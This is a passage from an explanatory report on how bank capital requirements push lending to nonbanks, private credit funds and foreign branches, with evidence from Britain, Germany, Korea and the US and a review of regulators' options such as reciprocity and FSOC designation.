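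Without nonbanks, though, borrowers would probably have fared worse. Lee and colleagues ran their model again, assuming that regulators raised bank requirements and also stopped nonbanks from expanding. During the transition, output fell up to four times as much, and interest rates on corporate loans rose up to six times as much. The model contains no banking crises, so it measures the cost of blocking leakage but not the possible gain in safety.

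The main danger to borrowers is that nonbanks may withdraw when borrowers most need credit. Nonbanks have no insured deposits, and most cannot borrow from the central bank in an emergency. Irani and colleagues tested whether nonbanks withdraw by following syndicated loans from the end of 2006 to the end of 2008. By then, 66% of the loans had left the register.

They found that a loan's survival depended on how its nonbank owners were funded. Hedge funds, securities dealers and other investment funds can face sudden withdrawals. When they owned 10 percentage points more of a loan, it was about 4.2 percentage points more likely to have disappeared by the end of 2008. Ownership by insurers and pension funds, whose obligations are long and predictable, had no such effect. Companies that lost credit this way did not replace it with other syndicated loans. Among listed companies, those with more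 nonbank lenders cut jobs and investment more.

Between 2007 and 2008, the average price of 116 traded loans fell by 8.8 cents on the dollar. The price fell by about 1.7 cents more for loans with a nonbank share 34 percentage points higher.

Nonbanks might have owned riskier loans to begin with, which would produce the same pattern. Irani and colleagues found no sign that companies with more nonbank lenders had been weaker before the crisis or performed worse during it, but they could not rule out hidden differences. Hedge funds and similar lenders owned only 2% of the average loan in 2006, so they cannot account for much of the overall credit crunch. The result is more useful as a warning about such lenders as their market share grows.

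### Private credit funds have more capital than banks

*Bank Capital and the Growth of Private Credit* (Chernenko, Ialenti and Scharfstein, 2024, last revised February 2026) is the most serious challenge to the usual account of leakage. If lenders operate outside banks to escape capital requirements, one would expect them to have less capital than banks. The paper tests this for business development companies, a kind of US private credit fund that must publish its loans and debts. These funds lend mostly to medium-sized companies owned by private equity firms. At the end of 2024 they had $441 billion of assets, about a fifth of the private credit industry.

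They applied bank rules to 111 of the funds and found a median capital ratio of 36%, compared with 13.0% for large US banks. The typical fund had borrowed 48 cents for each dollar of assets. Its ratio would have been higher if bank rules did not assign heavy risk weights to the shares that some funds own alongside their loans.

The funds' loans are riskier than most bank loans, so Chernenko and colleagues also ran the funds through a version of the Federal Reserve's stress test. The average fund lost 16.6% of its assets on bad loans and other investments over two years, and earned back about half of that in income. It still ended with a capital ratio of 30.4%, compared with 9.9% for the average bank in the Federal Reserve's own 2024 test, and only one fund fell below 4.5%.

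The other four fifths of the industry publish much less. Chernenko and colleagues argue that these funds are similar to the ones that publish more, because their managers report similar levels of debt in surveys and the banks that lend to them impose tight limits. Their argument is plausible, but surveys and lending limits are weaker evidence than published accounts.

These results show that private credit funds do not make loans with less capital than a bank would need. Bank regulation may still have played a role, because a rule can make a loan unattractive to a bank even if the lender that takes it over uses more capital. Chernenko and colleagues cite work by Davydiuk, Marchuk and Rosen, who find that these funds replaced bank lending partly because bank regulation became stricter.

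### Why a bank prefers lending to the fund

A bank can lend to a medium-sized company directly, or it can lend to a fund that lends to the company. The fund usually puts its loans into a separate legal vehicle, and the bank lends the vehicle about 65 cents for each dollar of good loans in it. Because the bank's loan is overcollateralized (backed by assets worth more than the loan), the company loans would have to lose more than 35% of their value before the bank lost anything.

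US rules treat the bank's loan to such a vehicle as a securitization and usually give it a risk weight of 20%, compared with 100% for a direct loan to the company. The table compares the two loans for a bank that needs capital equal to 10% of its risk-weighted assets, using the interest margins, losses and costs that Chernenko and colleagues estimate. The margin is the interest the bank earns above a benchmark rate.

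| Per $100 lent | Direct loan to the company | Loan to the fund's vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Risk weight | 100% | 20% |
| Capital needed | $10 | $2 |
| Margin per year | $6.50 | $2.65 |
| Margin per dollar of capital | $0.65 | $1.33 |
| Expected losses | $1.60 | $0.01 |
| Operating costs | $1.38 | $0.20 |
| Margin after losses and costs | $3.52 | $2.44 |
| The same, per dollar of capital | $0.35 | $1.22 |

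The direct loan earns more money in total, but the loan to the vehicle earns over three times as much per dollar of capital. After borrowing costs and taxes, the bank's annual return on its capital is about 22% on the direct loan and 54% on the loan to the vehicle. Chernenko and colleagues think a bank would keep capital of 20% against such direct loans, because these loans do badly in stress tests. At 20% for both loans, the returns fall to 13.3% on the direct loan and 29.3% on the loan to the vehicle.

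This result depends on the low risk weight. In the example above, the loan to the vehicle would return about 14% with a weight of 100%, less than the direct loan. The capital rules therefore affect who lends to these companies, even though the funds have plenty of capital, because they give the bank a reason to finance the fund instead of competing with it.

Other rules can reduce this incentive. For some banks, the tighter constraint is the leverage ratio, which requires capital equal to 5% of assets. Such a bank needs $5 of capital for the loan to the vehicle instead of $2, so its return falls to 24.3%, barely above the 22% on the direct loan.

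The 20% weight is also easier to defend than the treatment of conduits before 2008, because a private credit fund's own investors lose their money before the bank does. But if their money provides a 30% cushion, the weight stays at 20% until about 17% of the company loans have defaulted or fallen seriously behind, so the loans can deteriorate considerably before the bank's capital requirement rises.

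### Tax and supervision

Large banks such as Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan also manage their own private credit funds, even though a bank can borrow more cheaply than a fund and would seem better off keeping the loans itself. Chernenko and colleagues offer two explanations.

One advantage funds have over banks is tax. The tax disadvantage of equity that Kashyap and colleagues measured for banks largely disappears in a fund, which passes its income to investors without paying tax itself. Many of those investors are pension funds and endowments, which also pay no tax. Assuming a tax rate of 25% and capital of 20%, Chernenko and colleagues value the fund's tax advantage at 5% of the loan portfolio.

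The other is the cost of supervision. A bank that makes risky loans must satisfy several regulators about how it chooses and monitors them. Chernenko and colleagues could not observe this cost, so they calculated how high it would have to be for a bank to prefer managing a fund:

| How much more cheaply the bank can borrow, percentage points | Extra operating cost at which the fund is the better choice, percentage points a year |
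|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.03 |
| 1.00 | 0.43 |
| 1.55 | 0.87 |

Funds' operating costs are about 1.38% of their loans a year, so a bank's costs would have to be 2% to 63% higher than a fund's. The low end is easy to believe, but the high end would need further explanation, such as investors paying the funds excessive fees.

Supervisors seem to discourage these loans. In 2013, US regulators issued guidance on lending to companies with heavy debts, and supervisors commonly treat debt of more than six times a company's annual earnings as a warning sign. The average borrower from a private credit fund tends to have more debt than that. Two of the three agencies that issued the guidance withdrew from it in December 2025, but the Federal Reserve did not. If supervision is a major reason for the funds' growth, the banks that those two agencies oversee should begin to win back some of this lending.

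Chernenko and colleagues call the result "supervisory arbitrage". The term fits their evidence, though they infer the burden of supervision from banks' behavior rather than measuring it directly. Their account also widens the meaning of leakage, because supervision and taxes, as well as capital requirements, can push lending out of banks.

### How banks stay exposed

In *Where Do Banks End and NBFIs Begin?* (2024), Acharya, Cetorelli and Tuckman argue more generally that lending has changed form more than it has moved to nonbank financial intermediaries (NBFIs). A bank that once would have owned a loan now lends to the fund, mortgage company or securitization vehicle that owns it. Nonbanks depend heavily on this money, so a bank can still lose money when their borrowers default.

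The credit lines that banks promise to nonbanks create a second exposure. A fund may leave much of its line unused in good years and draw on it when investors want their money back or other lenders withdraw. The bank must then find the cash when its own borrowing has become more expensive. These credit lines resemble the liquidity guarantees that banks gave to conduits, except that the bank lends against collateral and does not promise to repay the fund's other lenders.

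In Chernenko and colleagues' sample, bank credit lines make up about two thirds of the typical fund's debt, and a typical fund with $100 million of assets owes banks roughly $32 million. Banks often also give credit lines to the companies that borrow from the funds. In a recession, the same bank could face demands for cash from both a fund and that fund's borrowers.

Nonbanks do not always rely on bank funding to grow. Bednarek and colleagues found no strong evidence that the thirteen German banks were lending to companies indirectly through nonbanks. The banks may have had little reason to set up such arrangements, because they had only eight months to comply with a measure that was meant to be temporary.

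A bank can also keep its loans and transfer some of the risk. In a synthetic risk transfer, it pays outside investors to absorb the first losses on a pool of loans. If investors cover the first $10 million of losses on a $100 million pool and the remaining $90 million gets a risk weight of 20%, a bank with a 10% requirement needs $1.8 million of capital instead of $10 million. In its *Financial Stability Review* (November 2026), the European Central Bank examines how much banks rely on these investors.

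A bank can lose money on a loan that seems well protected. Tricolor, an American company that sold used cars and lent to buyers with poor credit, went bankrupt in September 2025, and JPMorgan Chase wrote off $170 million it had lent the company. Prosecutors later alleged that Tricolor had pledged the same car loans to more than one lender. A cushion of 35% gives a bank little protection if another lender has a claim on the same collateral. Tricolor was not a private credit fund, and the loss was small for JPMorgan, but banks rely on the same kind of cushion when they lend to private credit funds.

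Regulators' concern continued into 2026. In October the FSB listed private credit among the main current risks (Basar, 2026, *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins*). A month later, the ECB warned that nonbanks remained vulnerable to many investments losing value at once, and that rising debt and withdrawals could leave investment funds short of cash. These warnings describe what could happen in a downturn and do not establish that private credit has already caused serious losses at banks. The FSB's 2025 report describes "severe limitations" in regulators' data on private credit, so outsiders would have trouble measuring such losses.

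### Whether total risk has risen

The evidence that capital rules push lending out of banks is strongest for term loans to companies, especially weaker ones. The amount of lending that moves is much less clear. In the US loan register, the effects are mostly small. In Germany, other banks probably gained more of the lending than nonbanks did. In Korea, however, the reform may explain most of a large shift. Claims that capital requirements created the nonbank sector, or even most of private credit, go well beyond these results.

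When loans move to nonbanks, the financial system can become safer or more dangerous, depending on who takes them over. Suppose a bank with a 10% requirement holds $100 million of company loans, backed by $10 million of capital. If a typical private credit fund holds the loans instead, its investors provide $52 million and a bank lends it the other $48 million. That bank needs $0.96 million of capital for its loan to the fund. In total, over five times as much of the owners' money is available to absorb losses on the company loans before any depositor is affected.

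The fund's investors also cannot leave as quickly as the buyers of conduit paper could. Some funds lock up investors' money for years. Others usually limit withdrawals to 5% of the fund's shares each quarter, and their directors can suspend withdrawals entirely. A run like the one in August 2007 is therefore unlikely to start among the funds' own investors. But borrowing limits could force the funds to lend less as their loans lose value, which would hurt the companies that depend on them.

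Events in 2008 suggest that credit becomes less reliable when loans move to hedge funds or other lenders that can lose their funding suddenly. Insurers and pension funds did not have this problem. A rise in nonbank lending therefore does not by itself show that a capital requirement has failed. Regulators also need to know how the new lenders fund themselves and how much they owe to banks, and much of that information is still missing for private credit.

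## How lending moves across borders when one country tightens

When a country raises its capital requirement, its companies can also borrow from foreign banks that follow another country's rules. The best evidence comes from Britain between 1998 and 2007. When the regulator raised banks' requirements, those banks lent less to businesses, and branches of foreign banks made up about a third of the reduction. There is weaker evidence that strict rules at home lead banks to lend more, or less carefully, abroad. Regulators have partly closed the loophole for foreign banks by agreeing to apply one another's requirements, but the agreement covers only one kind.

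### Branches and subsidiaries

A bank can operate in a foreign country through a subsidiary or a branch. A subsidiary is a separate company with its own capital, and the host country's regulator sets how much it must hold. A branch is part of the parent bank and has no separate capital. Its loans count toward the parent's risk-weighted assets, so the home country's rules apply. Home supervisors also set a requirement for the whole banking group, but a subsidiary must still meet the host country's requirement.

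When a government raises its capital requirement from 8% to 12%, the increase therefore applies to its own banks and the subsidiaries of foreign banks, but not to foreign banks' branches. For a $100 million loan to a local company, a domestic bank now needs $12 million of capital, while a foreign bank's branch still needs $8 million. On the simple arithmetic used earlier, the branch's funding cost for the loan is 0.24 percentage points lower.

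In an international financial center such as London, branches can outnumber the banks that the host regulates:

| Lender in Britain, 1998–2007 | Whose capital rules applied | Number studied |
|---|---|---|
| British-owned banks | Britain's | 48 |
| Subsidiaries of foreign banks | Britain's | 56 |
| Branches of foreign banks | The home country's | 173 |

The branches were much smaller on average, but in four industries they supplied at least 40% of bank lending.

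### The British evidence

Most countries at the time set the same minimum capital ratio of 8% for every bank. Britain's regulator, the Financial Services Authority, instead gave each bank its own minimum, which ranged from 8 to 23% and averaged about 11%. It reviewed most banks every 18 to 36 months and notified each bank's board of any change by confidential letter. In *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?* (2014), Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek used the regulator's records to study 132 of these changes.

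These changes are useful because the regulator seems to have based them mostly on a bank's organization, systems and reporting, not on how fast it lent or how well its loans performed. If the regulator had raised requirements for banks with failing loans, those banks might have cut lending anyway. Aiyar and colleagues found that past, present or future changes in loan losses did not predict changes in requirements.

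When a bank's capital requirement rose by one percentage point, growth in its lending to businesses outside finance was 5.7 to 8 points lower over about a year. A bank that would have increased this lending by 10% increased it by only 2 to 4.3%. The banks lent less and ran down the capital they held above the minimum, and did not noticeably raise new capital.

The size of this effect remains in doubt because a regulator who finds weak controls at a bank may also press it to grow more slowly, and the records would not show that pressure. This matters less for measuring leakage, because borrowers need a new lender regardless of why the old one pulled back.

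To measure leakage, Aiyar and colleagues matched each foreign branch with the regulated banks that lent to the same industries. When higher requirements reduced those banks' lending by 1%, the branch increased its own by about 3%. The branches started from a much smaller base, with total lending only about 11% of the regulated banks' total:

| Lender | Loans before, £ billion | Change | Change, £ billion |
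|---|---|---|---|
| Regulated banks | 100 | −1% | −1.00 |
| Foreign branches | 11 | +3% | +0.33 |
| Total | 111 | | −0.67 |

Branches therefore offset about a third of the cut. This figure is rough because it applies an average percentage change to branches of very different sizes. It also leaves out loans made directly from abroad and borrowing from nonbanks, so total leakage was probably higher.

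Other British-regulated banks did not seem to gain when a rival's requirement rose. Aiyar and colleagues found no significant response from them in preliminary tests. In Germany, other domestic banks probably took most of the business that the thirteen banks lost. The two countries probably differed because British-regulated banks faced an average requirement of 11%, while the foreign branches' home countries typically required only 8%, so the branches could lend more cheaply. In Germany, the domestic banks outside the 2011 order had the same advantage over the thirteen.

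### Rival branches and sister branches

Some foreign banks had both a subsidiary and a branch in Britain, so they could move a loan from one to the other without the borrower changing banks. In *Identifying channels of credit substitution when bank capital requirements are varied*, Aiyar, Calomiris and colleagues (2014) studied 21 such branches to find out how much leakage took this form.

When the subsidiary's requirement rose by one point, the sister branch's lending growth rose by about 35 points over a year. The effect was this large partly because some branches were small compared with the subsidiary, and it was weaker for larger branches. Branches also lent more when requirements rose at unconnected banks, but they responded 22 to 60% more strongly to a change at their own subsidiary, or roughly twice as strongly after the study adjusted for the relative sizes of branch and subsidiary.

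Leakage therefore came from competition between banks as well as from moving loans within a group. If Britain had made each foreign bank choose between a branch and a subsidiary, it would have stopped those transfers, but rival branches could still have taken business from regulated banks.

The effect may also be hard to reverse. Sister branches expanded when the subsidiary's requirement rose, but they did not shrink significantly when it fell. If this pattern holds generally, a country that raises its requirement in a boom and lowers it afterwards could permanently lose some lending. But the result comes from only 21 branches, and it did not hold when Aiyar and colleagues divided the sample further.

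The researchers found no sign that companies replaced lost loans by issuing bonds or shares, possibly because credit markets were calm in the years they studied. During the 2007–2009 crisis, large American companies did issue more bonds when banks cut lending.

### What happens to a bank's lending abroad

British evidence suggests that a higher capital requirement at home leads a bank to reduce its lending abroad rather than expand it, at least for loans made directly across borders. *The international transmission of bank capital requirements* (Aiyar, Calomiris and colleagues, 2014) tracked lending by 97 banks regulated in Britain to as many as 145 countries from 1999 to 2006. It compared banks lending to the same country in the same quarter, so a change in that country's demand for credit could not explain the differences between banks.

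A one-percentage-point rise in a bank's capital requirement reduced the growth of its cross-border lending by about 5.5 percentage points, close to the effect on lending inside Britain. The two effects should be similar, because a loan from London to a company in Brazil uses up capital under the same British requirement as a loan to a company in Leeds.

Banks first cut their lending to other banks, including their own foreign affiliates. These loans are often short-term, so a bank can reduce them by not renewing them. The study found no significant cut in lending to foreign companies and households, although it had much less data once it separated bank borrowers from other borrowers. Foreign companies could still suffer later if their local banks lost funding and lent less.

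Banks also cut lending significantly less in their most important markets, the countries that each received more than 4% of a bank's cross-border lending. OECD membership made no clear difference, even though the 1988 Accord gave longer loans to OECD banks a lower risk weight than similar loans to other banks. Established business relationships seem to have mattered more than the capital a particular loan required.

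Aiyar and colleagues measured how much a British decision reduced one source of lending to other countries. They did not examine whether other lenders replaced the lost credit, so the study does not show how much total credit those countries lost. It also leaves out loans made by the banks' foreign subsidiaries. Other countries' decisions probably affect lending abroad too. *Lessons from the United States* finds that American global banks adjust their lending when other countries change capital requirements.

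### Whether banks seek out laxer countries

Broader data suggest that banks do expand where rules are looser. Houston, Lin and Ma (2012), in *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows*, tracked the foreign claims of banks from 26 countries on 120 others between 1996 and 2007. These claims, which include loans, securities and stakes in foreign subsidiaries, grew by 2.9% a year on average. Houston and colleagues measured how strict capital rules were with an index based on regulators' answers to three surveys.

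Where the home country's index of regulatory strictness was one standard deviation higher, its banks' foreign claims grew by 1.05 percentage points more a year. A similar difference in the receiving country's index reduced growth by 0.77 points. For a country whose banks hold $100 billion in foreign claims, stricter rules at home would add roughly $1 billion a year to those claims. Large banks from strictly regulated countries were also more likely to own subsidiaries in countries with looser rules.

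This may be compatible with the British finding that a higher requirement reduced lending abroad, because the two studies measure different things. The British study looks at loans made from Britain in the year after a bank's own requirement changed. Houston and colleagues include lending by branches and subsidiaries abroad and compare whole national systems over several years. A bank could cut its cross-border loans soon after a rule change and still build up its business over time in countries with looser rules.

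The international figures do not separate safe loans from risky ones, so they cannot show whether the extra claims were risky. They also cannot establish cause, since a government might loosen its rules because foreign money is leaving, or tighten them because too much is coming in. Houston and colleagues found that their results held after several statistical corrections for this problem, but they concede that they cannot rule it out.

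Lax rules drew banks more strongly to countries that protected property and creditors well, presumably because a bank gains little from a low capital requirement if it cannot collect its loans. Such flows can be harmless or even useful. The economist Andrew Karolyi, who studied cross-border takeovers of banks, concludes that not all regulatory arbitrage is a cause for concern.

Ongena, Popov and Udell (2013) come closer to measuring risk in *When the cat's away the mice will play*, a study of foreign banks in central and eastern Europe. They used surveys of 9,613 companies in 16 countries to see which ones had trouble getting credit. They paid special attention to companies without an outside auditor, because lenders have less reliable information about them.

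They compared towns within the same country. In the Czech Republic, for example, the main banks belonged to Austrian, Belgian and French groups. If unaudited companies got loans more easily in towns where the Belgian-owned bank had more branches, differences between Belgian and Austrian rules might be the reason. Czech rules could not explain the difference, because they applied in every town.

Foreign banks had lower lending standards if their home countries put tighter limits on their activities, such as insurance or real estate business. Higher capital requirements had the same effect, but "to a lesser degree". In a 2011 draft, Ongena and colleagues found no significant effect of capital rules across the whole sample. They found one mainly among banks with weak supervisors at home, where it was significant under only one of three ways of weighting the banks in a town.

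The evidence about capital is weaker still because the index records matters such as whether banks must deduct unrealized losses, not how much capital a country required. The surveys also did not identify which bank had approved or refused a loan, so the study had to assume that companies dealt with the banks in their own town. A company without an auditor may also be a good borrower. The study makes it plausible that banks restricted at home take more risk abroad, but it provides little evidence of how much of that risk comes from capital requirements.

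### Reciprocity

The British leakage arose because the capital requirement depended on where the lender was regulated. Regulators can avoid this by basing the requirement on where the borrower is, much as an AI safety rule could cover every developer that sells in a country. They need each other's help to do this, because only a bank's home regulator sets the capital for its foreign branches. Under reciprocity, the home regulator applies the other country's requirement to its own banks' business there.

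Basel III requires this for the countercyclical buffer, an extra capital requirement that a country can impose when credit is growing dangerously fast and remove in a downturn. A bank that falls short of it faces limits on paying out its profits. Each bank's buffer is an average of the buffers in the countries where it lends to companies and households, weighted by how much of that lending is in each.

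Suppose a bank has $100 billion of risk-weighted assets, all of them such loans. It has 70% of them at home, where the buffer is zero, and 30% in a country with a buffer of 2%. It then owes

0.70 × 0% + 0.30 × 2% = 0.6%

of its risk-weighted assets, or $600 million. That is 2% of its $30 billion of loans in the second country, the same extra share that a local bank must hold. The buffer therefore gives the foreign bank no new advantage, whether it lends through a branch or directly from its head office.

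Basel III requires home regulators to match another country's buffer only up to 2.5%, though they can choose to match more. If the second country set its buffer at 4%, a local bank would need an extra $4 million of capital for a $100 million corporate loan, while a foreign branch might need only $2.5 million.

The obligation also applies only to countercyclical buffers. The minimums Britain set for individual banks before 2008 were not countercyclical buffers, so foreign branches could have undercut the regulated banks in the same way even if Basel III had been in force.

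Reciprocity also applies only to banks. Nonbank lenders do not have to hold the buffer in any country, and they may gain more business once foreign branches lose their advantage, as nonbanks in Korea did when requirements rose for all banks.

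## What regulators can do about leakage

Regulators can respond to leakage that reciprocity does not cover by extending the regulatory perimeter, lowering the capital requirement so that less business leaves the banks, or accepting some leakage. After 2008 they brought many conduits inside the perimeter but made little lasting progress with large nonbanks. In theory, a lower requirement can make the system safer by keeping lending where supervisors can see it, but only under narrow conditions. A higher requirement can also reduce total risk even if some lending leaves the banks, as long as not too much of it goes to much more fragile lenders.

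### The boundary problem

Any rule that works will cause some leakage. Goodhart, a former Bank of England economist, argues in *The Boundary Problem in Financial Regulation* (2008) that a rule that restrains banks penalizes them relative to firms just outside the perimeter, so business moves to those firms. An appendix to *The fundamental principles of financial regulation*, a report written soon after the 2008 crisis, develops the argument and adds that if banks make no effort to get around a new rule, the rule may be having no effect.

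The problem is dangerous because investors move money to less regulated firms in a boom and back to protected banks in a panic, which forces the firms they leave to sell assets quickly at low prices. The market for conduit paper followed this pattern around 2007. Requirements that rise in good times, such as the countercyclical buffer, are especially vulnerable because they widen the gap between banks and nonbanks just before a crisis. Goodhart, who proposed such a requirement with the economist Avinash Persaud, concedes that it has this weakness.

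Treating every lender alike would remove the boundary between regulated and unregulated lenders, but governments would probably also have to stop money from leaving the country. Cutting banks off from unregulated lenders would be difficult too, because a foreign bank could serve those lenders instead, or hedge funds could jointly set up an institution to provide the credit.

Goodhart advises regulators to draw the perimeter where customers are least likely to cross it. For example, if hedge funds lock up their investors' money, few people will treat them as a substitute for a bank deposit, so regulators can leave most of them alone. Goodhart also suggests that rules should bind only occasionally, when credit is growing fast. Firms would then have less reason to build permanent ways around them, though money could still flow out during the boom.

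### Extending the perimeter

Governments often extend the regulatory perimeter after they have had to rescue firms outside it. In the early 1970s, British "fringe banks" did much of the country's property lending outside the controls on ordinary banks. They collapsed with the property market in late 1973, and the Bank of England organized a rescue, known as the "Lifeboat", for the better ones. Britain had found that it could not let them fail, so it extended regulation to all banks in the Banking Act of 1979.

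Conduits had a similar history. From 2010, new US accounting rules made a bank put a conduit on its balance sheet if the bank directed the conduit's main activities and stood to gain or lose significantly from them. Selling notes that absorbed the expected loss, as Citibank had done, no longer kept a conduit off the balance sheet. US regulators also ended the exclusion they had granted in 2004, so the bank needed capital for all the conduit's assets. For $100 million of corporate loans, its requirement rose from $0.8 million to $8 million. For conduits that stayed off the balance sheet, the Basel Committee raised the conversion factor on short liquidity lines from 20% to 50% in 2009. Under Basel II's standardized approach, this raised the requirement for the same loans from $1.6 million to $4 million.

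These changes dealt well with vehicles that a bank both ran and guaranteed, but they do not cover independent private credit funds, because the banks that lend to these funds do not direct them.

The United States also lets regulators place individual nonbank financial companies under Federal Reserve supervision. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gave this power to a new Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of regulators led by the Treasury secretary. The council can use the power on a company whose distress or activities could threaten the country's financial stability, if two thirds of its voting members, including the secretary, agree. It used the power on four companies: the insurers AIG, Prudential and MetLife, and the lender GE Capital.

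GE Capital sold most of its business, and the council released it in 2016. Goodhart had recommended giving large firms this choice between shrinking and accepting regulation, because a smaller firm can fail without disrupting the market. The threat of designation was therefore useful even though GE Capital escaped supervision. However, firms may cluster just below the size at which such a rule applies, and many small firms that make the same bets can still fail together.

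MetLife went to court instead and won in 2016. The judge agreed that the company was eligible for designation but found that the council had broken its own standards, according to Simpson Thacher's *MetLife Wins Court Ruling Removing FSOC's "Too Big to Fail" Designation* (2016). The council had assumed that MetLife would fail, rather than assessing how likely that was, and had not estimated the damage a failure would do. The judge also said it had "intentionally refused to consider the cost of regulation". Courthouse News reported that the Treasury secretary, Jack Lew, said the ruling was wrong and called the power to designate nonbanks a critical tool. The next administration settled the case, and by the end of 2018 none of the four companies was still designated.

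The judge had a point, because the council cannot tell whether supervision is worth its cost without some idea of how likely a failure is. Suppose a company's failure would cost the economy $100 billion, and supervision would halve the chance of failure from 1% to 0.5% a year. Supervision would then be worth $500 million a year, and if it cost $600 million, the council should not designate the company. But if the chance of failure were actually 2% and supervision halved it, supervision would be worth $1 billion a year, and the council should designate the company. Nobody can reliably distinguish a 1% chance from a 2% chance, especially in a boom. The assets of the conduit Ormond Quay still had AAA ratings a few weeks before its sponsor needed a rescue. A strict test therefore makes it hardest to designate a company when designation would do the most good.

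The council has repeatedly changed its policy on using the power. In 2019 it decided to look first at risky activities across the financial system and to designate a company only as a last resort. It dropped that order in 2023 and, according to the Treasury Department, voted unanimously in March 2026 to propose restoring it. The proposal, published in the Federal Register (2026), would also require the expected benefits of a designation to justify its costs. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) notes that this follows the MetLife ruling. The council would also have to find a threat of "severe damage" to the economy, a higher standard than the one it adopted in 2023.

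Regulating an activity has an advantage over regulating a type of firm. If every holder of a loan-backed security must meet the same minimum margin, as Kashyap and colleagues proposed, nobody gains by moving the security from a bank to a fund. But the risk of a loan also depends on how its owner raises money, and a rule that covers only the lending would not address that.

When the council finds a risky activity, it would in some cases write to an existing regulator to ask what that regulator plans to do. This is another weakness in the procedure, because it works only if some regulator has power over the firms involved and is willing to use it. Otherwise the council's remaining option is designation, which the proposal would make harder.

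Rules on activities can leak too. If a government limits mortgages to 90% of a home's value, a buyer may get around the limit by taking out a second mortgage or borrowing abroad. Goodhart suggests that courts could refuse to enforce any home loan except a first mortgage from a bank located in the country. Foreign banks' subsidiaries would qualify, but their branches would not. Such a rule would probably work, but a government may have to go this far to protect even a simple limit.

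### Lowering the requirement

When regulators cannot monitor lending that moves to shadow banks, they may do better to let banks take more risk openly. Plantin (2015), in *Shadow Banking and Bank Capital Regulation*, builds a model in which a looser capital requirement can be safer because it keeps more lending where regulators can see it.

In a 2014 draft, Plantin describes a bank that funds its loans by selling claims that households use like money. If the claims turn out to be worth little, households spend less, and firms that had planned for more sales must cut production at a cost. The bank ignores that cost, so a regulator limits how much of the loans' risk the bank can pass on. But the bank can secretly sell claims to a money market fund, which passes the risk on to the same households.

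Suppose the bank's loans have a 90% chance of being good, and the bank has a 50% chance of having a profitable use for extra cash. Each claim pays $1 if the loans are good and nothing if they are bad. In the regulated market, the bank commits to sell the same number of claims whatever it later learns about its loans, so buyers pay 90 cents. In the secret market, a bank with bad loans always sells, while a bank with good loans sells only if it has a use for the cash. Out of 100 banks, 10 sell because their loans are bad and 45 sell because they have good loans and a use for the cash. Buyers can't tell them apart, so they pay 45/55 of a dollar, or about 82 cents.

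If the regulator makes the bank sell 10 fewer claims openly, the bank loses $9 of cash. To replace it, the bank must sell 11 claims in secret. Households then bear the risk of one more claim than before the regulator tightened the rule.

In the model, a stricter requirement within a certain range increases risk and leaves the bank no worse off. The regulator should therefore either loosen the requirement until secret sales stop being worthwhile or tighten it as far as possible. Tightening leaves the banks that sell in secret uncontrolled but makes the others very safe, so it is better if few banks are likely to use the secret market. If the best requirement is already loose enough to make secret sales unattractive, leakage does not matter.

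The case for loosening also depends on how expensive it is to avoid the rule. Plantin shows that if the cost of secret sales rises steeply enough as a bank sells more, the bank will not fully replace what it can no longer sell openly, and a stricter rule reduces total risk. In the model, the regulator also cannot find the secret sales, but real regulators eventually found the conduits and imposed capital charges on them. The fund that buys the claims in the model also has no capital. Conduits before 2008 had almost none, but private credit funds have plenty.

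American regulators made a simpler case for lower requirements in March 2026. In the Federal Reserve's transcript, Bowman argued that the new proposals would reduce the incentive to move mortgage lending, mortgage servicing and business lending out of banks. Another governor, Christopher Waller, observed that mortgage business had largely moved to nonbanks and doubted that anyone had intended this. Francisco Covas of the Federal Reserve's staff expected total lending to rise, even though the new weights would encourage banks to favor safer borrowers.

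Governor Lisa Cook voted to publish the proposals but had reservations. She accepted that they might bring mortgage lending back to banks and make mortgages easier to get, but she worried about removing the limits on mortgage servicing rights because those rights had caused banks significant losses in the financial crisis. They can lose value quickly, for example when interest rates fall and homeowners pay off their mortgages early. Cook also wanted better data on banks' exposures to certain nonbanks before judging how the proposals treat them.

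Lowering banks' capital requirements would probably not bring much of the lending back. Capital requirements explained only part of the growth in nonbank mortgage lending that Buchak and colleagues studied. The consultant Petrou (2024) considers capital rules the most important reason for the gap between American banks and nonbanks, but also points to new technology, government mortgage guarantees and states with lenient rules for nonbanks. A lower capital requirement would not change those other factors. The British evidence on sister branches also suggests that leakage may be hard to reverse.

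A lower requirement also applies to the loans that never left the banks. Suppose banks own $100 billion of typical mortgages. With a risk weight of 50% and a requirement of 8%, they need $4 billion of capital. If regulators cut the weight to 30% and the banks win back $20 billion of mortgages, they need only $2.88 billion for the whole $120 billion. This is reasonable if the old weight overstated the risk, but then the safety of the mortgages justifies the lower weight, and the hope of drawing lending back adds little to the argument.

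The argument is weaker still for private credit. The proposed 65% risk weight is for financially sound companies, whereas private credit funds lend mostly to heavily indebted ones. If those loans did return to banks, supervisors could watch them more closely, but the loans would have much less capital behind them than in a typical fund.

### Accepting some leakage

Regulators do not always mind when the banks they oversee lose business to lenders outside their control. According to Goodhart, Britain's bank regulators were relieved when foreign banks rather than British ones financed Canary Wharf, a huge office development in London. In his view, capital rules exist to keep important institutions from failing, not to stop anyone from making a risky loan.

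Whether leakage defeats a requirement depends on how much lending leaves and how risky it becomes. Let the risk of a loan be the yearly loss that people other than the lender's owners can expect to bear. If a share *s* of lending leaves the banks and the total amount stays the same, total risk falls when

(1 − *s*) × (old bank risk − new bank risk) > *s* × (nonbank risk − old bank risk).

The left side is the risk removed from the loans that stay at banks, and the right side is the risk added by the loans that move to nonbanks. As an invented example, suppose the expected loss per $100 of loans is $1.00 at banks before the change, $0.60 at banks afterwards, and $2.00 at nonbanks.

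| Per $100 of lending | 20% leaves | 40% leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Risk removed from loans that stay | 0.8 × $0.40 = $0.32 | 0.6 × $0.40 = $0.24 |
| Risk added by loans that leave | 0.2 × $1.00 = $0.20 | 0.4 × $1.00 = $0.40 |
| Total risk, compared with $1.00 before | $0.88 | $1.16 |

The higher requirement makes the system safer as long as less than about 29% of the lending moves to nonbanks. If nonbanks were safer than the banks had been, with an expected loss of $0.80, total risk would fall however much lending moved. The size of the leak alone therefore does not show whether the rule has failed. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *The Unintended Consequences of Banking Regulations* (2022) likewise concludes that the net result depends on which effect is larger.

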